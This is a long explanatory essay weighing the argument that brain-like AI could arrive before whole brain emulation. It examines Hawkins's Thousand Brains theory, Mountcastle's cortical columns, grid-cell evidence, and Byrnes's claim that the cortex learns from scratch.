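# Would a simple cortical learning algorithm bring brain-like AI early?

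## What is the argument that brain-like AI could arrive early?

Brain-like AI is artificial intelligence that reuses the brain's learning algorithms in ordinary software, without copying any individual brain. Nobody has yet built a brain-like AI with human abilities, but some researchers think people could do so fairly soon. They include Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm before turning to brain theory, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute. They think the whole cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, runs much the same learning algorithm, and that people could discover this algorithm and write it as a program. They and others compare this approach with whole brain emulation, which would use a scan of a particular brain's cells and connections to build a computer model that behaves as that brain would.

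### Neurons, layers and areas

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons through branching fibres. When enough input arrives, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a longer fibre to other cells. The junction where one neuron acts on another is called a synapse. The stronger the synapse, the more a spike there pushes the receiving neuron towards firing a spike of its own or, at some synapses, away from it. On the conventional view, learning consists mainly of lasting changes in and around synapses.

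The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of other cells, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. About 16 billion of the neurons, or 19%, are in the cortex. These figures are averages. The review cites three counts of cortical neurons, with means of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each count some people had at least twice as many neurons as others.

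The cortex is only a few millimetres thick. Anatomists divide most of it into six layers parallel to the surface, each with its own mix of cell types and typical connections. The argument about brain-like AI is mainly about this six-layered part, the neocortex, which writers on the subject often just call "cortex".

Anatomists also divide the sheet into areas. For example, one area at the back of the head receives signals from the eyes, and another, near the top, sends commands to the muscles. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* (2024) describes a map that Glasser and colleagues made from brain scans of 210 healthy young adults. They drew borders wherever thickness, connections, function or the amount of myelin (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres) changed sharply, and found 180 areas in each hemisphere, 97 of them new. The number seems fairly robust, since *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic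 map of the human neocortex* (2023) reports that three research groups reached about 180 by different methods. Much of the argument depends on whether these areas process information in 180 different ways, which the number of areas alone doesn't establish.

Many other structures lie beneath the cortex. Two of them, the hypothalamus and the brainstem, regulate basic bodily functions and produce reflexes and innate drives such as hunger.

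### Two kinds of source code

An emulation's code would look different from a brain-like AI's. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), Byrnes imagines the code of an emulation that nobody understands as billions of entries like "Neuron 782384364 has the following intrinsic neuron property profile", each followed by a list of measured properties and of the synapses that join the neuron to others. The code of a brain-like AI would look like an unusually complicated machine-learning project, with learning algorithms that a person can read and variables with names such as "value function" and "prediction error vector".

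Byrnes drew this contrast between two ways of uploading a person. Even in his readable version, where people can understand the algorithms, the person's memories and beliefs are copied from a scan as enormous tables of numbers. Brain-like AI keeps the readable program but starts with empty or random tables and fills them from experience instead of a scan.

Emulation is attractive because it might spare people the work of understanding the brain. In *The Age of Em*, which Byrnes quotes at length, the economist Robin Hanson argues that brains evolved to process signals reliably, so the few physical variables that carry the signals should be fairly isolated from the rest of the cell's chemistry. If so, engineers could learn how each type of cell turns input into output, measure how the cells connect, and run the whole system without knowing why it works. Builders of brain-like AI, by contrast,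 can ignore nearly all measurements of individual cells, but they have to know what the brain's circuits are for and what methods they use. They don't need to imitate the brain's materials either. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability), Byrnes proposes copying or reinventing the brain's high-level algorithms and data structures. His proposal doesn't involve chips that imitate spiking neurons.

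Artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, show how a short piece of code can produce vast contents. Their units are crude imitations of neurons, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that acts like a synapse's strength. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the connection's weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Nobody chooses the weights, which begin as random numbers. For each example, the training program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out which direction of change in each weight would shrink the error (called credit assignment), and moves each weight slightly in that direction.

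The length of the code barely depends on the number of weights. Suppose each of *n* units in one layer connects to each of *m* units in the next. The programmer writes one line, *y* = *f*(*Wx*), where *x* is the list of incoming signals, *W* is the table of weights and *f* is the fixed function. The table has *n* × *m* entries, so the same line handles a million weights when each layer has a thousand units and ten billion when each has a hundred thousand.

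*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a single file of 200 lines that trains and runs a GPT, the type of language model behind ChatGPT. The file covers every step from splitting text into units to adjusting the weights, and Karpathy writes that "Everything else is just efficiency." His network resembles OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 model whose largest version had 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion.

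But efficiency is a large omission. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026), an admiring commentary on the file, concedes that fitting the core technology of the AI boom into 200 lines may be an oversimplification. OpenAI also needed thousands of processors and hundreds of billions of fragments of text to get GPT-3 from such code. A learning program may be short and still need a lot of computing power to run, and a program modelled on the cortex would also need experience to learn from.

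There is reason to expect a similar disproportion in the brain, because the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. The human genome has about three billion letters, which hold roughly six billion bits at two bits each. The brain has something like a hundred trillion synapses, and naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits. Listing where each synapse leads would therefore take some 3.7 million billion bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. People must instead inherit rules for growing and adjusting connections. These could be rules for learning, but compact rules of growth could also lay down useful circuits before birth.

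### The five premises

Neither Hawkins nor Byrnes sets out the argument in exactly these steps, but it comes to this:

1. The cortex runs one algorithm, with local differences in settings and wiring.
2. The cortex learns its contents within a lifetime instead of inheriting them.
3. The algorithm is simple enough for people to find and to write as software.
4. The rest of what a mind needs, such as drives and reward signals, is obtainable.
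5. Finding the algorithm and building the rest takes less time than scanning and simulating a brain.

Uniformity would reduce the work, because a good understanding of one cortical area would carry over to most of the others. If each of the 180 areas had its own method, researchers would have 180 problems to solve. The idea has support outside Byrnes's circle; Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls it popular in neuroscience. It could be false even if everything else on the list were true. The cortex might contain dozens of different learning algorithms, each of them simple. The project would then take longer but could still succeed, and builders might not need all of the algorithms.

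If the claim about learning is true, the builder needs to reproduce only the cortex's algorithm, not its contents. Suppose instead that the cortex had identical circuitry throughout but inherited most of its contents, like a batch of identical computer chips that leave the factory with different software installed. Someone who copied the circuit would still lack the software, and might have to scan a real brain to get it. Losing the claim about learning would therefore weaken the argument far more than losing the claim about uniformity.

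Neither of these claims implies that the algorithm is simple. The same algorithm can be used in many places and still be complex, just as a single operating system with many millions of lines of code runs on hundreds of millions of phones. Byrnes estimates that the brain's algorithms have at most hundreds to low thousands of separate functional parts, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must also build the rest of the body. That bound covers the whole brain, and the cortex may need far fewer parts, but it allows for an algorithm considerably longer than 200 lines. "Simple" in this argument therefore has to mean that a research community could understand the algorithm, which is a weaker claim than that it would fit on a few pages.

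Byrnes is also optimistic because he thinks copying what a circuit does can be much easier than explaining how it does it. His example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* is a cluster of about thirty neurons in crustaceans that produces rhythms for the gut. Biologists have long had its wiring diagram but, after decades of work, still cannot fully explain how it functions. Yet a programmer can produce the same kind of rhythmic oscillation with one line of Python. Byrnes compares the cluster to a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a chip in 1996. It had 37 logic gates, relied on stray electrical effects between components, and ran differently on supposedly identical chips. On this view, evolution uses whatever physical quirks are available, but an engineer who knows what the circuit needs to do can leave them out.

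This argument is more persuasive about biological detail than about how difficult the remaining work is. The programmer can replace the crustacean's neurons because we already know a good mathematical way to produce an oscillation. Byrnes describes the cortex's job as building a predictive model and using it to choose rewarding actions. Plenty of existing programs do that in some fashion, but a builder wants to know how the cortex does it so well, which a description of the job doesn't explain.

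Even a short algorithm may take a long time to find. The main ingredients of Karpathy's file were public by 2019, but they had accumulated over decades. The standard procedure for assigning credit through many layers became widely known in 1986, the rule the file uses to set the size of its adjustments dates from 2014, and the network design dates from 2017.

Someone who knew the cortical algorithm would still need to supply rewards and other training signals. In *Two subsystems* (revised January 2026), part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes says that the parts of the brain that learn, including the cortex, make up more than 90% of its volume. The rest is a "steering subsystem", chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies these signals. He thinks a builder could omit most human drives, such as hunger and fear of spiders, but would probably need an equivalent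 of curiosity and perhaps an inbuilt pull towards people and speech. He suggests that a machine with undirected curiosity might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds. The project could therefore fail even if the cortical algorithm were fully understood. Being able to omit most drives matters all the more because Byrnes is much less confident that anyone can give a tidy account of the brainstem and hypothalamus. An instinct that helped human ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and hurt them in 499 would have survived, and there may be no neat description of what it computes.

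All four of these claims could be true and brain-like AI might still come after emulation, if theorists were slow and microscopes improved quickly. Byrnes answers that the two projects are not really independent. He doubts that anyone will get an emulation to work without understanding the brain, and if he is right, people will gain the knowledge needed for brain-like AI before the first upload. If uploads do come first, he expects brain-like AI to follow within a couple of years at most, barring strange events. If Hanson is right that engineers can build an emulation without understanding the brain, the projects are independent and in a straightforward race. A wiring map of a human brain would then help both projects, and Byrnes wants one too.

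A person can find every premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion, because the conclusion depends on several premises at once. Someone who gave each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the conclusion a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This figure is only an illustration, and it is a little low, since brain-like AI could still arrive early if the uniformity premise were only partly true.

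### Early compared with what?

"Early" can mean that brain-like AI comes before whole brain emulation. The five premises support this sense, and Byrnes uses it when he writes, in the comments under *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, that people will invent human-level AGI before mind uploading. In the essay itself, he guesses that AGI is a few decades away, but calls this a gut feeling that is not very well justified. He acknowledges that his view is uncommon and that many neuroscientists expect understanding the brain to take centuries. He thinks they mean a different project, one that explains every calculation in the brain and how the cells carry it out. By January 2026 he considered it plausible that researchers would understand the learning parts of the brain well enough for AGI within a decade or two, though he allowed that it could take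 longer.

"Early" can also mean before AI that owes little to the brain. None of the five premises bears on this. GPT models use units with adjustable connections, an idea taken loosely from biology, but their designers did not get the training procedure by studying the cortex, and further progress with such models does not depend on neuroscience. Suppose that brain-like AI arrived in 2045 and the first human emulation in 2080. Brain-like AI would be 35 years early relative to emulation, but if engineers had reached the same abilities by other means in 2035, it would be ten years late relative to their AI. Facts about the cortex can help to settle whether brain-like AI or emulation comes first. When engineers reach those abilities by other means depends on how fast AI companies advance with the methods they already have.

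## What do Mountcastle and Hawkins say every part of the cortex does?

The idea that the whole cortex runs one algorithm goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, a physiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In 1957 he reported recordings from 685 neurons in the region of the cat's cortex that handles touch and other body senses. *Parallel processing of cutaneous information in the somatosensory system of the cat* describes how he pushed electrodes into the cortex at right angles to its surface. All the neurons along such a path responded to the same type of stimulus and to overlapping patches of the body. Mountcastle concluded that the cortex works in vertical columns that run through all its layers.

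In a 1978 essay, Mountcastle pointed out that areas of the cortex do very different jobs but have remarkably similar circuits, and proposed that they all do the same thing to different inputs. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision mainly because it receives signals from the eyes. He also suggested that the human cortex grew large by repeating one basic unit many times. Hawkins's book *On Intelligence* calls the essay "the rosetta stone of neuroscience", according to the encyclopedia article *Vernon Benjamin Mountcastle*.

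The recordings support much less than the essay claims. They come from one sensory region of one species. They show that neurons in a column share a source of input, but not what the neurons do with it. Mountcastle also didn't specify the computation that every area was supposed to perform. Ten years later, in *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex* (1988), he was still trying to derive "general principles of cortical operation" from experiments on primates.

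### Memory and prediction

Hawkins has tried to identify the missing computation, and has revised his answer several times. His first version, in *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, starts from how easily people notice that something is wrong. In *Jeff Hawkins*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he points out that you would be surprised if a water bottle felt hot or its cap turned the wrong way, even though you hadn't consciously expected anything. Hawkins infers that the brain constantly predicts what each sense will detect next and uses the errors to correct its model of the world.

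Hawkins thinks the cortex makes predictions from stored sequences of patterns, such as the notes of a tune. When the start of a familiar sequence arrives, the cortex recalls what followed last time and compares it with what comes next.

In this form the theory gives the cortex a job without explaining how neurons do it.

### Neurons that prepare to fire

Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad, his colleague at Numenta, proposed a mechanism in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2016). Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the cortex functions.

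Their theory concerns the pyramidal neuron, the most common excitatory cell in the cortex. It has thousands of synapses, most of them on its branching input fibres, the dendrites. A few hundred synapses near the cell body can make the cell fire. A single synapse far out on a dendrite has almost no effect, but experimenters have found that if 8 to 20 neighbouring synapses are active together, the dendrite produces a small spike of its own. This raises the voltage of the cell body, but usually not enough to make the cell fire.

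Hawkins and Ahmad interpret the raised voltage as a prediction. A group of distant synapses responds to a pattern of activity that has often come just before the cell fired, and so primes the cell to fire again. If the expected input then arrives, the primed cell fires slightly earlier than its neighbours and inhibits them. If the input is unexpected, none of the cells it excites is primed, so many fire at once.

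Ten synapses are enough to identify a pattern among many thousands of cells if only a small fraction of the cells are active at any time. Hawkins and Ahmad consider a population of 200,000 cells, of which 2,000 (1%) are active. If a dendrite has synapses from ten of those 2,000 and needs all ten to be active, a different random pattern would activate all ten with a probability of roughly 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. If the dendrite instead had 20 synapses and needed only ten of them to be active, it would still respond even when half the cells in the pattern failed to fire. The chance of a false match would rise to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ by their formula (they print 10⁻¹⁸, apparently a slip), which is still negligible. At 20 synapses per pattern, a cell with 6,000 synapses could recognise about 300 patterns.

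These cells can learn overlapping sequences. Suppose a network has learned ABCD and XBCY, where each letter is a pattern of input. It should predict D after ABC and Y after XBC, so it needs some record of how the sequence began. In the model, each letter activates a set of minicolumns, which are thin vertical stacks of cells that all receive the same input. When B follows A, one primed cell fires in each of B's minicolumns, and when B follows X, different cells in the same minicolumns fire. These two groups of B cells prime different cells for C, so the C cells that fire after AB prime the cells for D, and those that fire after XB prime the cells for Y. If the network receives only BC, it predicts both D and Y.

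In Hawkins and Ahmad's simulation, random elements limited accuracy to 50%. The network reached that limit, while a version that predicted the next input from the current one alone reached about 33%. This shows that the mechanism works in a computer. Real neurons produce dendritic spikes, but their role as predictions is a hypothesis. *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons*, by a separate group, presents a version with more realistic neurons because the original's learning rules correspond only partly to known biology.

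### A finger on a coffee cup

Unlike the notes of a tune, the parts of a cup can be felt in any order, so memory for sequences is not enough to predict what a finger will feel next. The brain also has to take account of how the finger moves.

In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World*, Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017) imagine someone reaching into a black box to identify an object by touch. One touch with one finger is rarely enough. After several touches the person recognises a coffee cup, and can then predict what the finger will feel wherever it moves on the cup. Hawkins and his co-authors conclude that the brain must represent where the finger is relative to the cup, using coordinates fixed to the cup, which are called a reference frame. They argue that each patch of skin needs its own location signal, because each fingertip is in a different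 place, and they propose that each column calculates one. They say that they deduced this signal and did not observe it.

*A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells in the Neocortex* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) suggests how a column might do so. Grid cells are neurons that keep track of where an animal is. They are found in the entorhinal cortex, a region closely connected with the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor of a room. Because this pattern repeats, a group of cells with the same spacing can't identify a place on its own, but several groups with different spacings can do so together.

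As a simplified example, suppose an animal moves along a straight line and three groups of cells repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps. At position 7, their readings are the remainders when 7 is divided by 3, 4 and 5, or (1, 3, 2). If the animal moves two steps forward, each group advances by two, starting again from zero when it reaches its limit. This gives (0, 1, 4), the code for position 9. Together, the three groups have only 12 cells but distinguish 60 positions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of ten groups that each distinguish 20 places and can together represent about 20¹⁰ locations, or ten trillion. The brain updates the code from its own movement commands, so the code works even in the dark.

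Hawkins and colleagues propose that every column in the neocortex has cells like these. The column learns an object as a set of features at locations, much as a rat learns a room as a set of landmarks at locations. Suppose someone knows a mug, a bowl and a drinking glass, and reaches into the box with one finger:

1. The finger touches a rim. All three objects have rims, so the cells that stand for all three become active.
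2. The finger moves down four centimetres, and the location code changes to match. For the mug and the glass, the column now predicts a straight wall. For the bowl, it predicts a wall that slopes inwards.
3. The finger feels a straight wall, which eliminates the bowl.
4. The finger moves around the side and meets a handle, which eliminates the glass.

In the column, cells in layer 6 represent the location, cells in layer 4 the feature at that location, and cells in layer 3 the object. The activity in layers 4 and 6 changes with every movement, while the activity in layer 3 settles into the pattern for "mug" and stays the same.

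A person can recognise an object faster by touching it with several fingers. If the index finger's evidence fits a mug or a glass, and the thumb's evidence fits a mug or a jug, only the mug fits both. Hawkins calls this voting. During learning, the cells for "mug" in different columns are often active together, so the connections between them strengthen. Later, these cells reinforce one another, and cells for other objects become less active. The columns settle on the object that fits all the evidence, even if most of them favoured another at first. With enough columns, a single grasp may be enough to recognise the mug, although learning it takes movement.

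Columns for vision work in the same way, with a patch of the retina in place of a fingertip. The brain therefore has hundreds or thousands of models of a mug rather than one, each based on a different part of the sensory input, which is why Hawkins calls this the Thousand Brains theory. He presented it to a general audience in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*.

### How many columns, and how similar?

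Hawkins says the human cortex has about 150,000 columns. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he compares the columns to grains of rice stacked side by side and says each column has several hundred minicolumns and perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 neurons. This roughly agrees with the usual count of 16 billion cortical neurons, or about 107,000 per column.

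The figure comes from dividing the area of the cortex into pieces of about one square millimetre; nobody has counted the columns. Hawkins and colleagues (2019) call the column "a convenience of nomenclature" and say it has no physical border. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025) gives a diameter of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, which would imply roughly half a million to two million columns. Anatomists dispute whether columns are real units, but the theory mostly depends on small patches of cortex doing the same thing, wherever one draws their edges.

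Hawkins doesn't claim that the patches are identical either. He told The Jim Rutt Show that nature adjusts the common algorithm in different places. His example is the primary visual area, which has extra machinery in monkeys and humans that dogs, cats and rats lack. He reasons that since those animals can see, the extra machinery isn't essential for vision, and that researchers should first work out what all the areas have in common. This is a sensible order of work, but it makes the claim of a common algorithm harder to test, because one can't tell whether a difference is a minor adjustment or a second algorithm without knowing what the first algorithm is.

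### Why have a hierarchy?

Neuroscientists usually describe the visual cortex as a hierarchy. The first visual area, V1, detects simple features such as edges. The next, V2, combines them into more complex features, and cells respond to complete objects only after several stages. If even the columns in V1 can model whole objects, Hawkins needs another explanation of what the later areas do.

Hawkins's 2019 answer was partly that different regions recognise objects of different sizes. V1 would recognise the smallest legible letters, and V2, whose cells take input from wider patches of the retina, would recognise larger ones. For objects made of other objects, such as a cup with a logo on it, he and his colleagues proposed a new type of neuron, the displacement cell, which would represent the offset between a point in the logo's reference frame and the same point in the cup's. A column could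 then store the logo's position on the cup without learning the logo again.

By 2025 Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay had found that describing the logo's place on the cup takes more than the location, orientation and scale they had assumed would be enough. A logo may bend in the middle or grow larger towards one end, and people learn such oddities in a few glances. They now propose that the cortex learns the relationship between logo and cup point by point, using two areas at once. While the eye rests on the logo, a column in the lower area represents the logo and a column in the higher area represents the cup. Connections going up carry the identity of the logo, which the higher column treats as a feature at that point on the cup. Connections coming down carry a prediction of which object the lower column should find and where on that object it should be. Either area can represent the same object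 at different times. The higher area may represent a dog while the lower one represents its head, and a moment later the higher area may represent the head while the lower one represents an eye.

The areas also work in parallel. V2 gets some input from the retina that doesn't pass through V1, and as far as anyone knows, every column sends signals to parts of the brain that control movement. Hawkins and his co-authors call this mixed arrangement a "heterarchy", and *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes software that copies it.

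The new version also gives a large role to the thalamus, a structure beneath the cortex that passes on nearly all its sensory input. If you tilt your head by 20 degrees, the image on your retina tilts by almost as much, but you can still read. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay suggest that cells in the thalamus rotate the input for each column to match the orientation in which the column learned the object. They propose a circuit that could do this, but have no detailed account of how the thalamus would calculate the orientation of the logo relative to the cup. They describe their treatment of scale as a best guess.

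The common algorithm is therefore more complicated than the one in *On Intelligence*, and it now also involves parts of the brain outside the cortex. The rotation is easy to write in software, since it only requires multiplying coordinates by a small table of sines and cosines. Learning useful objects and reference frames from raw experience is harder.

### From similar tissue to a similar algorithm

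The theory's examples mostly involve touch and vision, but Hawkins wants it to cover all thought. He and his colleagues suggest that in mathematics, an expression could take the place of a sensed feature, and an operation that transforms the expression could take the place of a movement. They write in the 2019 paper that language and other high-level thought are "highly likely" to use the same location-based framework, because all cortical regions have such similar anatomy.

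This combines two inferences, one of which is that similar tissue runs a similar algorithm. That is plausible, because we wouldn't expect circuits that do unrelated work to look so much alike. But ordinary anatomy shows cell types and their connections, while the argument for brain-like AI depends on how those connections change with experience. Two artificial networks can have the same layers and pattern of connections and still learn by different rules. Similar tissue is therefore better evidence for a common circuit than for a common learning algorithm.

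The other inference, that the shared algorithm is the one Hawkins describes, is much weaker. Other researchers have proposed different computations for the same repeated circuit, so Mountcastle could be right about uniformity even if Hawkins is wrong about what every column does. For example, *Brain-AI convergence* discusses a theory from 1999 in which the neocortex works like a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into the activity of a few units. That kind of network can learn without movement or reference frames. *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* starts from Hawkins's sequence memory but adds mechanisms for working memory, timing and attention.

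Hawkins's argument about fingers makes a good case that the brain keeps track of where each fingertip is on a cup, but it doesn't show that every column has a full set of location cells either. A few specialised areas could calculate the locations and send them to the rest. Hawkins thinks every column has them because the grid-cell mechanism is complicated, so evolution is more likely to have reused it than to have invented another. *Generalized Simultaneous Localization and Mapping (G-SLAM) as unification framework*, by researchers outside his group, calls it "not unreasonable" to treat the hippocampal system as a template for the neocortex, since that system is itself made of cortical tissue. But they doubt that every part of the neocortex qualifies, and suggest that a part would need to sense and act fairly independently of the others.

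### What recordings show so far

Some parts of the theory rest on direct observation. Experimenters have repeatedly recorded grid cells in the entorhinal cortex and have measured dendritic spikes. Signals about movement reach layer 6 even in V1, as expected if that layer tracks location. Cells in layer 4 get about 45% of their synapses from layer 6 and less than 10% from incoming sensory fibres, which fits the idea that they combine features with locations.

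Researchers have also found grid-like signals well outside the hippocampal region. Several groups have seen them in scans of human frontal and parietal cortex during tasks that involved navigating real or abstract spaces. Scans can't pick out single neurons, but one group recorded grid-like activity directly from cells in people's brains, and another reported grid cells in the touch cortex of rats. In the closest match to the theory, Yu and colleagues (2025) found grid-like responses in human parietal cortex that represented where coloured circles lay within a larger object.

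These results show that some neocortical areas may use such a code for some tasks, but not that every column does. In *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) say that the functions of these signals outside the hippocampal region "remain elusive", and call their own explanations speculative. Two of them had reported the grid cells in rats, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the idea. Hawkins and colleagues themselves accept that there is no conclusive evidence for object-based reference frames in all columns, or for grid cells in layer 6.

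The claim that low-level areas represent whole objects has some support. Researchers can use the combined activity of many neurons in early sensory areas to work out which complex object an animal or person is perceiving. The usual explanation is that higher areas send this information back down. Hawkins and his co-authors reply that some cells in V1 and V2 respond to which object an edge belongs to, and do so too quickly for feedback alone to explain it. The 2019 paper offered mainly indirect evidence for displacement cells, from the connections of certain neurons in layer 5. Voting is also a conjecture, because the long-range connections it requires exist but could serve other purposes.

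The theory would be hard to refute with the recordings that are easiest to make. If a column represents objects through the joint activity of many cells, each cell on its own may look like a simple feature detector, as the conventional theory also predicts. Hawkins and his co-authors also say that finding grid cells throughout the cortex would strongly support the theory, but that their absence wouldn't disprove its main claims, because the cortex might represent locations in some other way.

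Hawkins and his co-authors do offer sharper tests. Some neurons in V1 respond to edges at a particular angle, and the standard assumption is that this angle is relative to the retina. They predict that when an animal looks at a familiar object, some of these neurons will keep responding to the same edge of the object as it rotates. If the animal sees only a pattern of stripes, the same neurons should stop responding when the stripes turn.

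## What does it mean to say that the cortex learns from scratch?

In Hawkins's theory, a column can't recognise a mug until it has learned one. Byrnes makes a broader claim, which he calls learning from scratch. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), another part of his series, he proposes that the whole cortex starts out sending signals no more useful to the animal than random ones, and that they become useful only as the cortex learns during the animal's lifetime.

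He thinks the same is true of the striatum, a group of structures beneath the cortex, and of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. By his figures, the cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%. He defines the cortex broadly, to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala, and he allows for minor exceptions. In 2024 he lowered his estimate of the share of the brain that learns from scratch from 96% to "more than 90%", because he no longer counted the thalamus or the pallidum.

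For people who know machine learning, Byrnes compares the newborn cortex to an artificial neural network with random weights, which produces garbage until someone trains it. For neuroscientists, Byrnes compares it to a memory system, which is valuable but doesn't help an animal that has no memories yet. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex is a very sophisticated memory system of this kind.

### What a newborn cortex already has

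A cortex that learns from scratch still has innate features. Byrnes thinks the genome provides its learning rules, its rules for turning what it has learned into output, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as learning rates, which may change with age. All this could be very elaborate. He says the cortex would still learn from scratch even if each of 50,000 parts ran a wildly different learning algorithm, although he doesn't believe they do.

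He doesn't deny instinct either, but he locates it in the steering subsystem. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another brainstem circuit that makes them run. Learning can also serve an inherited purpose. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell a good song from a bad one but has no recipe for singing. The learning parts of its brain could find the song by trial and error. All birds of that species might end up singing much the same song, which we would reasonably call innate.

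Learning from scratch is also a narrower idea than plasticity, the term neuroscientists use for any lasting change that activity or experience triggers in the brain. In the mouse hypothalamus, a certain connection strengthens when the mouse wins fights, and the stronger connection makes the mouse more aggressive. The connection works like a score counter in a video game. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may adjust millions of numbers, and would probably perform better with more. Byrnes thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many such counters but little or nothing that learns from scratch. Plasticity in a brain region is weak evidence for his hypothesis because nearly every region has some.

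### One algorithm, many skills

Learning from scratch doesn't require cortical uniformity, but Byrnes thinks anyone who accepts uniformity should probably accept learning from scratch too. The adult cortex handles vision, language, planning and movement. If all its areas run much the same algorithm, something else must explain why they do such different things. Learning from different inputs and training signals would explain the differences, and Byrnes says he can't see how uniformity would make sense without learning from scratch.

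His example is the transformer, the network design that GPT models use. Engineers have trained transformers to produce text, images, music and commands for robots. A transformer with random weights can do none of these things, and which ones it learns to do depends on its training.

Transformers show that one learning algorithm can acquire many skills, but not that the cortex has such an algorithm. Their versatility also depends on engineers, who decide how to divide pictures or movements into units the network can process, choose how to measure error on each task, and often train a separate network for each one. Nobody prepares the data for a developing brain, and many of its areas learn at the same time, partly from the output of other areas that are still learning.

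Jacob Cannell made a similar case in 2015, describing the brain as a "universal learning machine". He argued that people inherit a learning and reward system, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits, and that they learn every significant mental algorithm. He contrasted this with evolved modularity, the view that the mind consists largely of specialised, inherited mechanisms. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, to reject his own hypothesis because they favour evolved modularity. He counts Hawkins and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as agreeing with him, but says that most neuroscientists have never explicitly asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

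A third possibility, sometimes called evolutionary pretraining, is that all areas of the cortex could share one circuit and one learning rule but inherit different starting weights, so that each had a head start on its usual job. This would reconcile uniformity with inborn skill, which Byrnes says he can't see how to do. His most specific argument against the idea is that some of the brain's wiring seems to be random.

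### Random wiring

In Byrnes's example, a restaurant chain wants to predict sales at possible new sites from local data, such as unemployment and grocery prices. An engineer first mixes the data at random in many combinations and passes each mixture through a nonlinear function, which turns a few streams of data into thousands. The weights in this mixing layer never change. Only the next layer learns, by using the mixtures that happen to be helpful and ignoring the rest.

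Neuroscientists call this pattern separation, because two inputs that overlap heavily can activate quite different sets of cells after the mixing. The engineer in the restaurant example would probably get better results by training both layers. But training a single layer is easy, and it is unclear whether real neurons can assign credit through several. Random mixing would give the brain some of the benefit of a second trained layer without the need to assign credit through both.

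Neuroscientists think that tiny, numerous neurons called granule cells do this mixing in several places. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half of all the neurons in the brain. They also occur in the hippocampus and in layer 4 of many cortical areas, and fruit flies have similar cells, called Kenyon cells. Byrnes's argument runs as follows:

1. Within a small cluster of granule cells, chance decides which cell connects to which of the nearby inputs.
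2. The same cell therefore carries different information in different individuals, even if they are genetically identical.
3. The genome can't specify in advance which cells the next layer should respond to, or how.
4. The next layer has to learn this, however much natural selection would favour a head start.

Suppose the tenth cell in a cluster responds to ripe fruit in one fly and to smoke in its identical twin. An inherited instruction to approach whenever the tenth cell fires would lead the first fly to food but the second into danger.

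The best evidence for the first step is that genetically identical flies differ in how their Kenyon cells connect. Byrnes is less sure about vertebrates, but he argues that random mixing has useful mathematical properties and that the genome is too small to specify the inputs of 50 billion cells one by one.

A neuroscientist who commented on Byrnes's essay accepted the argument for flies and the cerebellum but doubted that it applies to the cortex. The motor cortex lacks a distinct layer of granule cells. In sensory areas, layer 4 forms an orderly map, so neighbouring cells respond to similar things. Species separated by as much as 64 million years of evolution share the regular structure of these maps. If the cells in a cluster carry nearly the same information, the genome could specify how the next layer should treat the whole cluster without specifying each cell's connections. The commenter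 added that connections from layer 4 to the layers above aren't random, because they reach particular parts of the receiving dendrites. Byrnes could reply that learning produces this order, but he would need evidence that the order is absent before learning begins. His argument is therefore much stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex.

### How much can the genome specify?

A full list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome. Even if each synapse could only connect to one of 10,000 nearby cells, so that naming its target took about 13 bits instead of 37, the list would still be more than 200,000 times too long.

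Small animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect to which needs about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold 2,000 times that much.

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019), a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, uses the same arithmetic to argue that most animal behaviour is innate and that the genome encodes it as compact rules for wiring. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size, so people don't necessarily have to learn whatever the genome can't list.

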